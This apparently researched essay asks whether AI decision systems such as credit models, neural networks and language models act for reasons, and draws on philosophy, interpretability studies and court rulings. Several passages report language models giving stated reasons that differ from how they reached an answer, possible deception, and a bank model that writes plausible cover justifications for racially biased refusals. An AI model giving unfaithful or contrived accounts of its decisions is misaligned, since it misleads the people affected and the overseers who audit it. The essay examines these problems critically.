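On interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, rather than identifying a special kind of inner state. Zerilli's use of Dennett seems to fit this view. Graff argues that anyone who offers such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision-maker saw things that way, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. If a loan officer cites the defaults, we can ask why they bothered her, and she may say that she didn't want the bank to lose money or the applicant to get deeper into debt. With the loan model, we run out of such answers almost immediately.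 Its scores rise with defaults because many past borrowers with defaults failed to repay, which explains how training set the weights but isn't a concern of the model's.

Baum and colleagues could reply that Graff asks for more than they claimed, since they explicitly drop the requirement of awareness. To that extent, the disagreement is about the word "reason". But the word matters in practice. Graff fears that it will create false expectations and perhaps lead people to rely on these systems too much. An applicant who is told that the defaults were "the model's reason" may suppose that the model weighed them against the illness that caused them, when the file never mentioned the illness.

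Babic and colleagues also deny that the usual methods supply a model's reasons, but they argue from different premises. They imagine Tom, a patient whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney and who demands to know why. In their view, an effective explanation would have to give him a motivating reason. LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide one, but they produce only a formula fitted afterwards. The formula also isn't a good normative reason, one that would justify Tom's place in the queue, because the fitting process doesn't reliably track moral considerations.

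Babic and colleagues say that the motivating reasons behind complex models "are not accessible to us", which suggests that the models might have some. They also say that nothing like Dennett's beliefs and desires can emerge from these fitted formulas, though their criticism, they say, doesn't depend on attributing such attitudes to machines. If the problem is access, better interpretability could reduce it. Graff's objection would remain even if researchers could trace every step, unless they found something in the network that amounted to treating the defaults as favouring an answer.

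In a passage from *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the blogger Downes quotes, Taylor (2023) observes that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being like oneself. Asking an automated system for its reasons would then be a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Tom could still ask the people who built the system and chose to use it.

### Reading neurons as reasons

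Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to find reasons inside neural networks mathematically. They treat each neuron as a reason that supports some statements and opposes others, with a numerical strength. They present their method as a first step towards the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a statement, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

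The method begins with a set of possible situations. For a loan network, these could be the files of past borrowers and what each borrower later did. A researcher runs the network on every file and lists how active a given neuron was each time. This list is the neuron's "reasons vector". For example, if the first two of four borrowers defaulted, and a neuron's activity was 1 for those two and 0 for the others, its reasons vector is (1, 1, 0, 0).

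Now imagine someone who thinks that an applicant is equally likely to resemble any of the four, so that the probability of default is one half. To find out how the neuron should change this belief, we multiply each borrower's probability by *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the neuron's activity, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of default is

(e + e) / (e + e + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.73

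The strength of the reason is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds. The odds of default were 1 to 1 and are now about 2.72 to 1, so the strength is

½ × ln(2.72 / 1) ≈ 0.5

A negative strength would mean that the neuron counts against default. To combine several neurons, the researcher adds their vectors.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They found, for example, that one neuron "speaks for" the statement that the image shows a 3, with a strength of 2.36. A reason of that strength multiplies the odds by about 112. If 10% of the images are 3s, it raises the probability that the image shows a 3 to about 93%.

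They then tested whether these neurons affect the network's answers. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity was the strongest evidence against it and pushed that activity in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network stopped recognising the digit every time. It was harder to make the network report a digit that wasn't there. Altering the 20 neurons that gave the strongest evidence for the digit worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten.

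The experiments are good evidence that the strengths identify neurons that influence the output, but they don't show that the network has reasons in Graff's sense. The strength depends on how a neuron's activity is associated with the correct answers, and on starting probabilities that the researchers choose. It measures how far the neuron's activity would support a conclusion for someone who began with those probabilities. Similarly, a thermometer reading can give us a strong reason to believe that it is cold outside without the thermometer having that reason.

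Hornischer and Leitgeb also say that they mean epistemic reasons, so a neuron in the loan network could at most be a reason to believe that the applicant will default. It couldn't be a reason to conclude that the lender ought to refuse unless someone added a standard for good lending. If past borrowers whose surnames began with K had defaulted unusually often, a neuron that responded to the letter K would also be a reason to expect default, however unfair it would be to use it.

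### Language models that state their reasons

An applicant can't argue with the loan model about the number it produces. If a lender used a language model to assess applications instead, the applicant could ask why defaults matter and get an answer, then mention the illness and perhaps get a concession. The applicant could keep asking Graff's further questions, but the answers would also have to be accurate.

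Some philosophers think that having reasons is mostly a matter of giving them and answering challenges to them. On Robert Brandom's view, giving a reason means taking on a commitment, which you have to defend, repair or withdraw if others show that it conflicts with something else you have said. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) applies this view to AI and argues that a system can count as a rational agent if it can play the "game of giving and asking for reasons". On this account, a neural network's extreme complexity doesn't disqualify it.

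Marchettoni's conclusion is conditional, and it is difficult to decide whether a given language model meets the condition, which requires more than producing suitable sentences. Suppose the model agrees with one applicant that missed payments during a short illness shouldn't count. A conversation doesn't ordinarily change the model's weights, so the model may still count missed payments during a similar illness against the next applicant. A loan officer who did that would be breaking a commitment. The lender could test the model with many pairs of files that differ only in whether illness caused the missed payments. It could also try both good and bad objections, because withdrawing a reason when challenged is weak evidence if the model does so whatever the objection.

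A language model's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced its answer. Sarkar (2024) argues that such statements aren't really explanations, because they don't accurately reflect the process behind the output. In Anthropic's addition study, for example, the model's output described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed another method.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is more likely than a later explanation to be part of what produces the answer. It can still be incomplete, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, as Anthropic's interpretability team has noted. Zerilli could also assume the good faith of a simple risk model because it wasn't sophisticated enough to deceive, but that assumption may not hold for a language model.

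The evidence shows that a language model's stated reason needs checking before anyone treats it as the one the model acted on, but it doesn't show that models have no reasons. The people in the choice-blindness experiments also misreported what had influenced them, and we don't usually infer that people never act for reasons. A stated reason may be a good argument for the answer even if the model didn't act on it, as the schoolbook method was for the sum. An applicant could then use it to assess the refusal, but not to find out whether something else, such as their surname, had affected it.

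Knoks and Slavkovik are more pessimistic about systems that learn from human feedback. They think these systems can offer no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Language models trained this way can say much more than that, so the objection must be that training rewarded them for sounding justified, and that people might reward a persuasive bad reason as readily as a good one.

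### How people explain a car's behaviour

People readily explain machines in terms of purposes, whether or not the machines have reasons. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used 14 short driving scenes and asked 54 people to explain in their own words what a blue car had done. Depending on the instructions, participants described how the scene had influenced the car, why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal, or what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

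The raters judged explanations in terms of purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy people found an explanation was how much it seemed to be about a purpose. Participants were just as likely to mention a car's mental states when they thought it was driving itself as when they thought a human was driving.

Earlier research had favoured counterfactual explanations. In a study by Celar and Byrne, a program decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied with the explanation "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement that 5 units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people adopt the intentional stance only when a system is complex enough to seem like an agent. A car that changes lanes to reach an exit probably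 seems more like an agent than a formula that applies a limit does. A credit model may be closer to the alcohol program, so the driving results don't show that refused applicants would want to hear about the model's purposes.

The results also do not show that the cars had purposes, because participants wrote the explanations from watching the scenes, and the ratings measured how good the explanations seemed, not whether they matched the software. If explanations that cite a purpose seem trustworthy whether or not they are accurate, that somewhat supports Graff's worry about over-reliance. Peters similarly worries that people who hear a machine's "reasons" will expect it to stand by those reasons as a person would. Kolářová and Schmude note that people judge a system in normative terms once it appears to act for a reason. People may then argue with the model when they should be arguing with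 the lender.

### The reasons of the institution

Unlike the loan model, the lender has aims, can say why it thinks defaults matter, and can change its policy when someone shows that the policy is unfair. People already talk about institutions in this way. Zerilli gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings because it believes the ban is necessary to protect local recreational facilities. To attribute this belief to the council, it is enough to know which considerations influenced most of the members who voted, without finding the belief in a single brain.

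On this view, "we refused you because of your defaults" can state a reason, even though "the model refused you because of your defaults" gives only a cause. The view also makes clear who has to answer for the decision. Babic and colleagues say the people responsible for an unjustified algorithmic decision are to blame for it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) likewise holds that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters. Institutions can have that ability even with opaque systems, as long as AI doesn't largely take over the decision and leave people only to check its outputs.

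But the lender can't acquire reasons just by changing "the model" to "we" in its letters. Suppose it uses a neural network, and its staff see only the score of 0.8. Their reason for refusing is that the score was above 0.6 and they trust the scores. They haven't considered the defaults, just as someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast hasn't considered the air pressure. The defaults are the lender's reason only if someone there looked at them, or at least knew that the model counts them and decided that it should. The lender can read the simple formula's weight of +0.5 for recent defaults and decide whether to endorse it, but with the network it would first need a causal explanation good enough to show what it was endorsing.

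## Right results reached on the wrong basis

If the lender's staff refused the 900-euro applicant only because of the score, someone could still open the file after a complaint, find the two defaults and write a sound defence of the refusal, even though nobody relied on that defence at the time. A decision is justifiable if a sound defence of it exists, and justified if the decision-maker also made it on defensible grounds. An officer who refuses an unaffordable loan out of dislike for the applicant has made a justifiable decision that isn't justified, and philosophers and courts disagree about whether that applicant has anything to complain about.

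### The appeal court and the bribe

Babic and colleagues think the real basis of a decision usually doesn't matter, and they compare AI decisions with appeals in American federal courts. An appeal judge normally accepts the trial judge's findings of fact, including which witnesses were believable. She checks the trial judge's opinion for legal errors and unsound reasoning. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too friendly to the police, but she still reviews the opinion as written.

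Babic and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and that even the trial judge may not know what caused the decision. They also imagine a judge who has to decide whether "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act includes wetlands. Whether wetlands connect to rivers is relevant to that question, but the judge's own wish to protect wetlands is not. They conclude that people can write justifications for AI decisions afterwards, because a justification doesn't claim to report a motive.

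In a footnote, they allow an exception. If the appeal judge had evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, that would be relevant.

What moved a judge to a decision matters even when the stated reasons are sound. A bribed judge might write a flawless opinion in favor of the side that paid, which would have won anyway. If only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, the bribe would change nothing. The bribe may matter as a sign of hidden mistakes, since the appeal court depends on the trial judge's honest view of the witnesses. But then it would be harmless in a case that turned purely on a point of law, which the appeal court can check for itself. Most people would still want a different judge to hear that case, presumably because the losing side was entitled to one who decided it on the merits.

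The exception is also hard to limit to bribes, because a judge who always believes the police may get as many cases wrong as a corrupt one. Courts have practical reasons not to investigate such bias in every appeal, since doing so would be slow and would often prove nothing. Those reasons are weaker for a lender's model, which can process the same file a thousand times with one detail changed.

### A reasonable ground for every refusal

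The philosophers who devised Chemo largely share Babic and colleagues' view, but they also describe a case that challenges it, called Bank Loan. A bank uses one model to recommend whether to lend and a second to justify whatever the first recommends. Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank refuses, and the second model's justification is that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. The bank typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660.

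Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, because lenders can reasonably differ about how much risk to take. The banker sees one case at a time, doesn't remember what the system wrote about earlier applicants, and agrees with the system each time. Language models can now write such letters for any number of refusals.

Sam's refusal may not even be justifiable. A bank that refused everyone below 720 could defend turning him away, but his bank lends to white applicants who score 680, so it doesn't have the policy described in the letter.

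The philosophers agree that using this system would be unjust. They think the remedy is for the bank to audit its justifications regularly for consistency, not to find out how the first model works. An auditor who compared Sam's letter with a white applicant's would notice the two cut-offs. They expect less from inspecting the model. They argue that in a society with a history of racial injustice, race or a proxy such as an address will help to predict repayment, so even a model they would call procedurally fair may use it.

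An auditor can discover that one letter gives a cut-off of 720 and another gives 660 just by comparing the letters. But suppose the letters don't mention cut-offs. Sam's cites his short time in his job, another Black applicant's cites high rent, and both statements are true. No two letters conflict, so to find the bias the auditor would have to compare applicants with the same score, income, job history and rent, and check whether race still affected who got a loan.

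That is a causal question, with the usual difficulties. The white applicants might have had larger savings that the auditor didn't know about, for example. A better audit would send the system pairs of invented files that differed only in the applicant's race, or in a name that suggests it. The auditor wouldn't need to look inside the network, so the philosophers are right that a bank can detect the injustice without knowing the model's internal workings. But such an audit is worth doing only because how an output came about affects whether a decision meets the right standards, and the philosophers deny that it does.

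They reply that fairness depends on the bank's procedure, which may differ from the model's. They imagine a bank that refuses everyone who scores below 700, including Shyam, an Indian man with 680. The bank then starts using a system whose letters cite 700 but whose real cut-off for Indian applicants is 710. By luck, no Indian applicant has scored between 700 and 710. The philosophers consider the refusals so far fair, because the banker has made the same decisions for the same reasons as before.

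That seems right about those refusals, since all the applicants would have failed the honest rule too. But an audit of the bank's past letters would find nothing wrong, while testing the model on one invented applicant with a score of 705 would expose the problem. The philosophers expect the banker to notice when a real applicant has a score of 705, because the letter would have to give either the true score, which passes, or a false one, which would not match the bank's records. This safeguard works for a rule with one number, but a banker who can check every refusal against such a rule has little need for the model.

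### Courts that demand the actual grounds

Judges treat government agencies more strictly than they treat one another. The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a company that owned water and gas suppliers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. Under the final plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, reasoning that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

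The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule for company managers. The Commission's lawyers then made a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might well have the power to make one. But the Commission hadn't relied on that experience when it made the order, and the Court held that it had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

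In the same judgment, the Court kept the rule that an appeal court must uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back for a judge to reach the same result again would be wasteful. An appeal court can supply the right legal ground itself, but Congress had given the policy judgment in *Chenery* to the Commission, so no court could make it for the Commission. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated.

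Justice Black dissented, with two colleagues. He thought the Commission's reasons were clear enough and doubted that "more words or different words" would add anything. Later events partly supported his view. The Commission reconsidered, rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favour. The managers gained little from the first judgment except a decision made on grounds the Commission was prepared to defend.

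*Chenery* distinguishes an agency's reasons at the time from reasons that its lawyers think of later, but doesn't address whether the original reasons were sincere. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), after the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary's only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that the Commerce Department had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to request the data. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added* reproduces a passage in which the Court accepts that agencies often have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but says that the sole stated reason in this case seemed "contrived".

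The law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) describes the rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained", so this is an unusually clear case of a decision failing because of its real basis. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications" for important decisions and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of judicial review, according to the Sun Journal. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He expected opponents of future governments to make full use of the precedent, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports. Justice Breyer and three others would have ruled against the Secretary even if the reason had been sincere, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data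 less accurate.

In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Canada to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a decision's outcome must be more than "justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision must also be "justified" by the reasons the decision-maker gives (reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*). Philosophers use almost the same pair of words. The Court also said that a reasonable outcome can't stand if the decision-maker reached it "on an improper basis" (quoted in sanchom's *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*).

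Fillmore Riley's *Key takeaways from the Supreme Court's decision* explains that earlier Canadian judgments had suggested a reasonable outcome could stand despite flawed reasoning. Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025) describes the effect of the later, stricter rule in an immigration case, where the Court voted seven to two to set aside a tribunal's decision for three failures of justification, including its reliance on precedents that differed from the case before it.

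The Canadian sense of "justified" is mostly about written reasons, so it is a little weaker than the one defined above. A system like the one in Bank Loan could write Sam a letter that met the requirement on its face. A court would need evidence about the bank's other decisions to find out that the letter was a cover. (These doctrines apply to public bodies. Data protection and credit law set different rules for private lenders.)

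The argument in *Chenery* still fits a lender quite well, because setting the cut-off at 0.6 is the lender's judgement to make. If nobody there considered the cut-off and a consultant later showed that 0.6 was sensible, the refusals would be justifiable, but nobody responsible for them would have made the judgement that justified them.

### Networks that learned part of a rule

The argument is weaker where a rule fixes the right answer and leaves nobody any discretion. Someone who doesn't meet the conditions for a benefit isn't entitled to it, whatever the agency's computer took into account. But the system's basis for one correct answer can still affect how it treats the next person. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested this with an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

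1. be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man;
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years;
3. be married to the patient;
4. not be absent from the UK;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks on 2,400 made-up claimants, half of them eligible. Each claimant's file contained the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. The ineligible claimants fell into six equal groups, and everyone in a group failed the same condition. Their other details were random, so most failed several conditions. The networks were right on 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases.

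To see whether the three networks had learned the age condition, Bench-Capon tested them on claimants who met the other five conditions and differed only in age and sex. Two networks approved claimants of almost any age. The third, which had the lowest score, took some account of age but still approved claimants who were far too young. All three ignored the distance condition.

A little arithmetic shows how they could do so well. There are 1,200 ineligible claimants, 200 for each condition. Suppose that a network knows *k* of the conditions and assumes that everyone meets the rest. It catches every claimant in the groups for the conditions it knows. It also catches most of the others, because each has roughly a one-in-two chance of happening to fail any given condition. The number it wrongly approves is therefore about

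200 × (6 − *k*) / 2^*k*

That is 500 people when there is one condition and 25 people out of 2,400 cases when there are four. A network that ignores both age and distance can therefore still be correct in about 99% of cases.

On harder cases, where every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Bench-Capon then retrained them on cases of this kind, and the network with one hidden layer (a stage of calculation between input and output) scored nearly 98% on the harder test. It also applied the age rule much more accurately, though it still let people qualify 15 years early. Its score on the original test was 99.25% both before and after retraining, so that test could not show which version had the better basis for its answers.

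These networks were tiny by modern standards, but the result wasn't caused by old software. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment 50 times with newer methods, and again with 50,000 training cases. They also built separate tests for the age and distance conditions, each using cases where only that condition decided the answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer.

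| Training cases | Ordinary test | One-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, often failing several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400, failing only one | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, often failing several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, failing only one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

In the age test, 57.5% of the claimants were ineligible, so a network that refused everyone would have scored higher than the first group of networks did. Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped modestly, and choosing better cases made a large difference. But the researchers could choose better cases only because they already knew the rule.

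Steging and colleagues found a similar problem with a real Dutch legal rule on when people must pay for damage they have caused. Networks trained on 500 cases were right 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary tests, but they often ignored the requirement that the wrongful act be attributable to the person. The paper reports that they wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases that failed only this requirement. That doesn't quite fit its accuracy figures, which imply a rate between a half and three-quarters, but even a half would be alarming in a court.

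Feature attribution detects this kind of fault only some of the time. In a follow-up, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the benefit networks. For a network trained on 2,400 of the original kind of case, SHAP gave distance no more importance than the irrelevant facts, which exposed the fault. For a network trained on 50,000 such cases, SHAP ranked distance and type of patient as important, although networks trained this way scored only 64% on the distance test. A list of important facts can't show that the network was using the right facts in the wrong way.

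### Correct verdicts from language models

Language models state their reasons, so a reader can compare the reasons with the verdict. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. When they told it which steps a proper legal analysis should follow, three law students rated its reasoning more thorough, at 4.45 out of 5 rather than 3.95. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, the same as always predicting a violation. This suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning. It doesn't show that better reasoning makes predictions worse, because with only 22 cases the drop amounts to a single verdict. The students also rated only the analysis in the model's answer, not the hidden reasoning before it, which was usually longer.

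A system's stated reasons may also contradict the component that makes the decision. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) tests systems that combine a language model with formal rules, on disputes about whether a bankrupt person's earlier transactions can be undone under Dutch law. In one case, the rules correctly rejected a legal presumption because the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The written explanation still relied on the presumption, as if the two events had been less than a year apart.

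A true reason can also mislead people if it is one of several. Imagine a 40-year-old man who claims the invented benefit for visiting his partner in hospital. The agency correctly refuses and tells him that he has to be married to the patient. He marries her and applies again, but the agency refuses because he is 25 years too young. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds this kind of failure in explanations by 20 language models across seven sets of rules. More capable models gave advice that worked more often, but models of all kinds did worse as the number of independent grounds for refusal grew. Asking the models for every rule that applied closed much of the gap.

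## What has to be justified: the decision, the rule or the use of the model

A lender that tries to justify turning down the 900-euro applicant might be defending this one refusal, its rule of refusing everyone who scores above 0.6, or its choice to use a prediction model instead of having loan officers read the files. Justifying one of these doesn't necessarily justify the others. If the applicant's file contains another customer's defaults, the refusal is a mistake even if the rule is sensible. Using the model may be wrong even if it is accurate and the cut-off is sensible, for example if the lender promised every applicant a personal hearing.

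In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. He imagines a son who asks why a man, J, is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father needs a different kind of answer, such as that it protects good people from bad ones. A judge justifies jailing J by what he did, while a legislator justifies the system of punishment by its expected effects.

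The lender's staff are like the judge when they compare a score with the cut-off, and the committee that chose the model and the cut-off is like the legislator. Telling an applicant "you scored 0.8 and we refuse everyone above 0.6" justifies the decision under the lender's rule. An applicant who still objects has to challenge the rule or the use of the model. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Rawls's paper make a similar point about baseball. A player who asks for a fourth strike is probably asking what the rules are, and a player who seriously wants one has to argue for changing the game.

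### Publishing a system's design

Feature attribution helps an applicant very little in arguing about the rule. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes that institutions publish the information people need to judge whether a system's decisions are justified. Three parts of this information describe the system's design. The paper's main example is a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists.

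| Part | What the institution publishes | At the stadium |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The goals, the limits on pursuing them, and why they matter | Prevent an attack, without treating people unfairly or causing too much disruption |
| Translation | How the designers turned the goals into something measurable | Turning away an innocent fan counts as exactly as bad as admitting a terrorist, and fairness means equal error rates across race and gender groups |
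| Performance | How well the system meets those measures, and how the designers tested it | Overall accuracy, error rates for each group, and whether the system does worse in poor light |

Loi and colleagues expect people to object to these choices. A security expert might say that admitting a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. A simple calculation supports this objection. In a crowd of 50,000 with one terrorist, a system that admitted everybody would be right 99.998% of the time. It would also pass the fairness test, because it would have the same error rates in every group. An explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan would not reveal this problem.

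The fourth part, consistency, concerns how the institution uses the system. The institution has to prove that it applies the same algorithm to everyone. Computer scientists think it can do this even when nobody understands the algorithm's rules. Consistency doesn't make a rule fair, since an employer can consistently reject everyone from a certain neighbourhood. Retraining a model can make decisions inconsistent. If a lender retrains its model every month, the same applicant might get a loan in May but not in June. Loi and colleagues want institutions to announce such changes when the stakes are high, and to justify them by considerably better performance.

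Design publicity doesn't require the institution to convince everyone. It has to state its choices and reasons clearly enough for others to criticise them.

### Justifying decisions based on wrong predictions

Even a well-designed model will make mistakes about individuals. Loi and colleagues argue that the resulting decisions can be justified anyway. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The model's goals and constraints are worth pursuing.
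2. The model achieves them well enough, and its remaining mistakes would be impossible, too costly or wrong to eliminate.
3. The institution applies the model consistently.
4. If an institution is just, judged by its general tendencies, and officials run it consistently and impartially, then its individual results are just as well.

It follows that every decision is just, even those based on wrong predictions. The second premise allows for mistakes because some of the information that would prevent them doesn't exist, and collecting the rest might be expensive or invade people's privacy. Loi and colleagues add that some outcomes, such as whether a prisoner succeeds on parole, depend on free choices that the person hasn't yet made.

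They defend the third premise against someone who accepts the system but asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" They imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource by lottery. An official recognises one patient as the head physician's son and gives him the resource without a draw. An arbitrary exception like this fails to treat patients with equal respect, and if the hospital made exceptions for everybody who wanted one, the lottery would no longer achieve its purpose.

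Rawls made a related argument about punishment in 1955. He imagined an institution that let officials convict an innocent person whenever they thought making an example of someone would benefit society. One such conviction might do some good, but giving officials this power permanently would be dangerous. Nobody could easily check how they used it, and people would no longer know whether a convict was guilty.

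The fourth premise comes from Rawls's later theory of justice, and it is the most doubtful. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that Rawls thought a fair procedure makes the result just only in some cases. One is a fair lottery, where any winner is just because no particular person ought to win. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. He classed criminal trials differently. The right result of a trial is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and no procedure always achieves it, so convicting an innocent person is unjust even when the court follows the procedure perfectly.

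Morss disagrees with Rawls about trials, arguing that pure procedural justice best represents what we want from a criminal justice system. But Loi and colleagues can't easily treat lending as a lottery, because they judge a model partly by how often its predictions are right. They could reply that Rawls also judged economic institutions by their results, particularly by how the worst-off groups fare, without supposing that anyone was entitled to a particular income beforehand.

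That reply seems to work only where the person has no independent claim that the procedure is meant to respect. An innocent defendant has a claim to be acquitted. Someone who correctly declared their income to the Australian government would have owed it nothing even if income averaging had been right about 99% of other people. But a loan applicant doesn't usually have a claim to a lender's money just because they would pay it back. The argument is much more convincing for loans than for debts or punishments.

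### A thousand refusals

Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants who score above 0.6. If it had lent to them, 700 would have defaulted and 300 would have repaid. (The lender wouldn't normally know this, since people who don't get a loan have no chance to repay it. It could estimate the figures by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.)

The cut-off of 0.6 treats a bad loan as two-thirds as serious as turning away a good borrower. On that scale, the two options cost:

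Refuse all 1,000: 300 × 1 = 300

Lend to all 1,000: 700 × 2/3 ≈ 467

Refusing them is better overall if these costs are right. Someone who thought turning away a good borrower was more than 7/3 times as serious as making a bad loan would prefer to lend to the whole group.

One of the 300 has a score of 0.8. The lender can truthfully tell this person that about seven in ten of the people it refuses would default, that about eight in ten people with their score would, and that it doesn't know whether they themselves would have defaulted. It can't truthfully say that they would have, and it shouldn't write that they "cannot afford the loan", because they can.

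If the costs are defensible and the lender had no practical way to pick out the 300, this person has good reason to accept that the lender acted reasonably on its evidence. They have no reason to accept that the lender was right about them, or that anyone who knew all the facts would have refused. The refusal is justified in the same way as carrying an umbrella on a day that stays dry. A lender may be unable to offer a stronger justification, though many refusal letters imply one.

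The condition about picking people out is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 of the 300 could prove that a past illness had caused their defaults, and so could 25 of the 700. Only 25 of these 125 people, or 20%, would default. Refusing them all costs 100, while lending to them all costs about 17. Unless checking the medical evidence is very expensive, the lender should ask for it, and the model's omission of illness is a poor reason to refuse them.

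Reviewing these cases wouldn't be like favouring the head physician's son. Loi and colleagues consider arbitrary exceptions and exceptions for everybody who wants one, but a lender can also make an exception for everyone who meets a published test, and apply that test as consistently as the cut-off. An applicant who mentions an illness is often asking for a better rule, which others could use too.

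The other 200 good borrowers have no such evidence. They are refused loans under a policy that mainly helps other people, such as approved borrowers who pay lower interest. That may be acceptable when they can try another bank. But if every bank buys its scores from the same company, all of them may turn away the same 200 people. The use of the model then needs a stronger defence than any one bank could give for its own cut-off.

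### The reliable psychiatrist

The philosophers who devised Chemo think that reliability isn't enough to justify a decision to the person concerned. They imagine a parole hearing at which a psychiatrist with an extremely good record of predicting reoffending gives an opinion. If the board keeps the prisoner in jail, she and her family will want to know what makes it true that she is still dangerous, and if it releases her, the public may want to know what makes it true that she isn't. On this view, the board has to give the facts that make its decision correct, which don't include the psychiatrist's track record.

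They also think that reasons can show when to distrust a reliable system. Suppose one algorithm is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and gives them. If the two disagree about a case, and the second algorithm's reasons reveal something decisive that the first missed, the case is probably among the 1% that the first gets wrong.

The parole example is a serious objection to relying on test results alone. If the board cites only the psychiatrist's record, the prisoner can do little except dispute the statistics. If it tells her that she threatened a guard in March, she can reply that it was someone else, or that the guard had attacked her. She also has much more at stake than a loan applicant, since the board is keeping her locked up.

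However, the board can't always explain how it could be true that she is dangerous. If "dangerous" means that she will reoffend, and the psychiatrist is wrong about her, then it isn't true. The board can only give her evidence that she poses a risk, such as a threat to a guard, and some prisoners who make threats never reoffend. Reasons about her give her something to answer, but if the prediction is wrong, she is still in the same position as the 300 good borrowers.

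### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue in which fifty older white patients in poor health are ahead of fifty younger, healthier Black patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. The hospital could defend the procedure, for example by showing that a fair lottery set the order, so Tom had the same chance of first place as everyone else. Or it could defend the distribution by showing that the kidneys went to the people who needed them most or would benefit most. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this distribution could be justified. They don't decide whether procedures or distributions matter more in general, because they suspect the answer depends on the setting.

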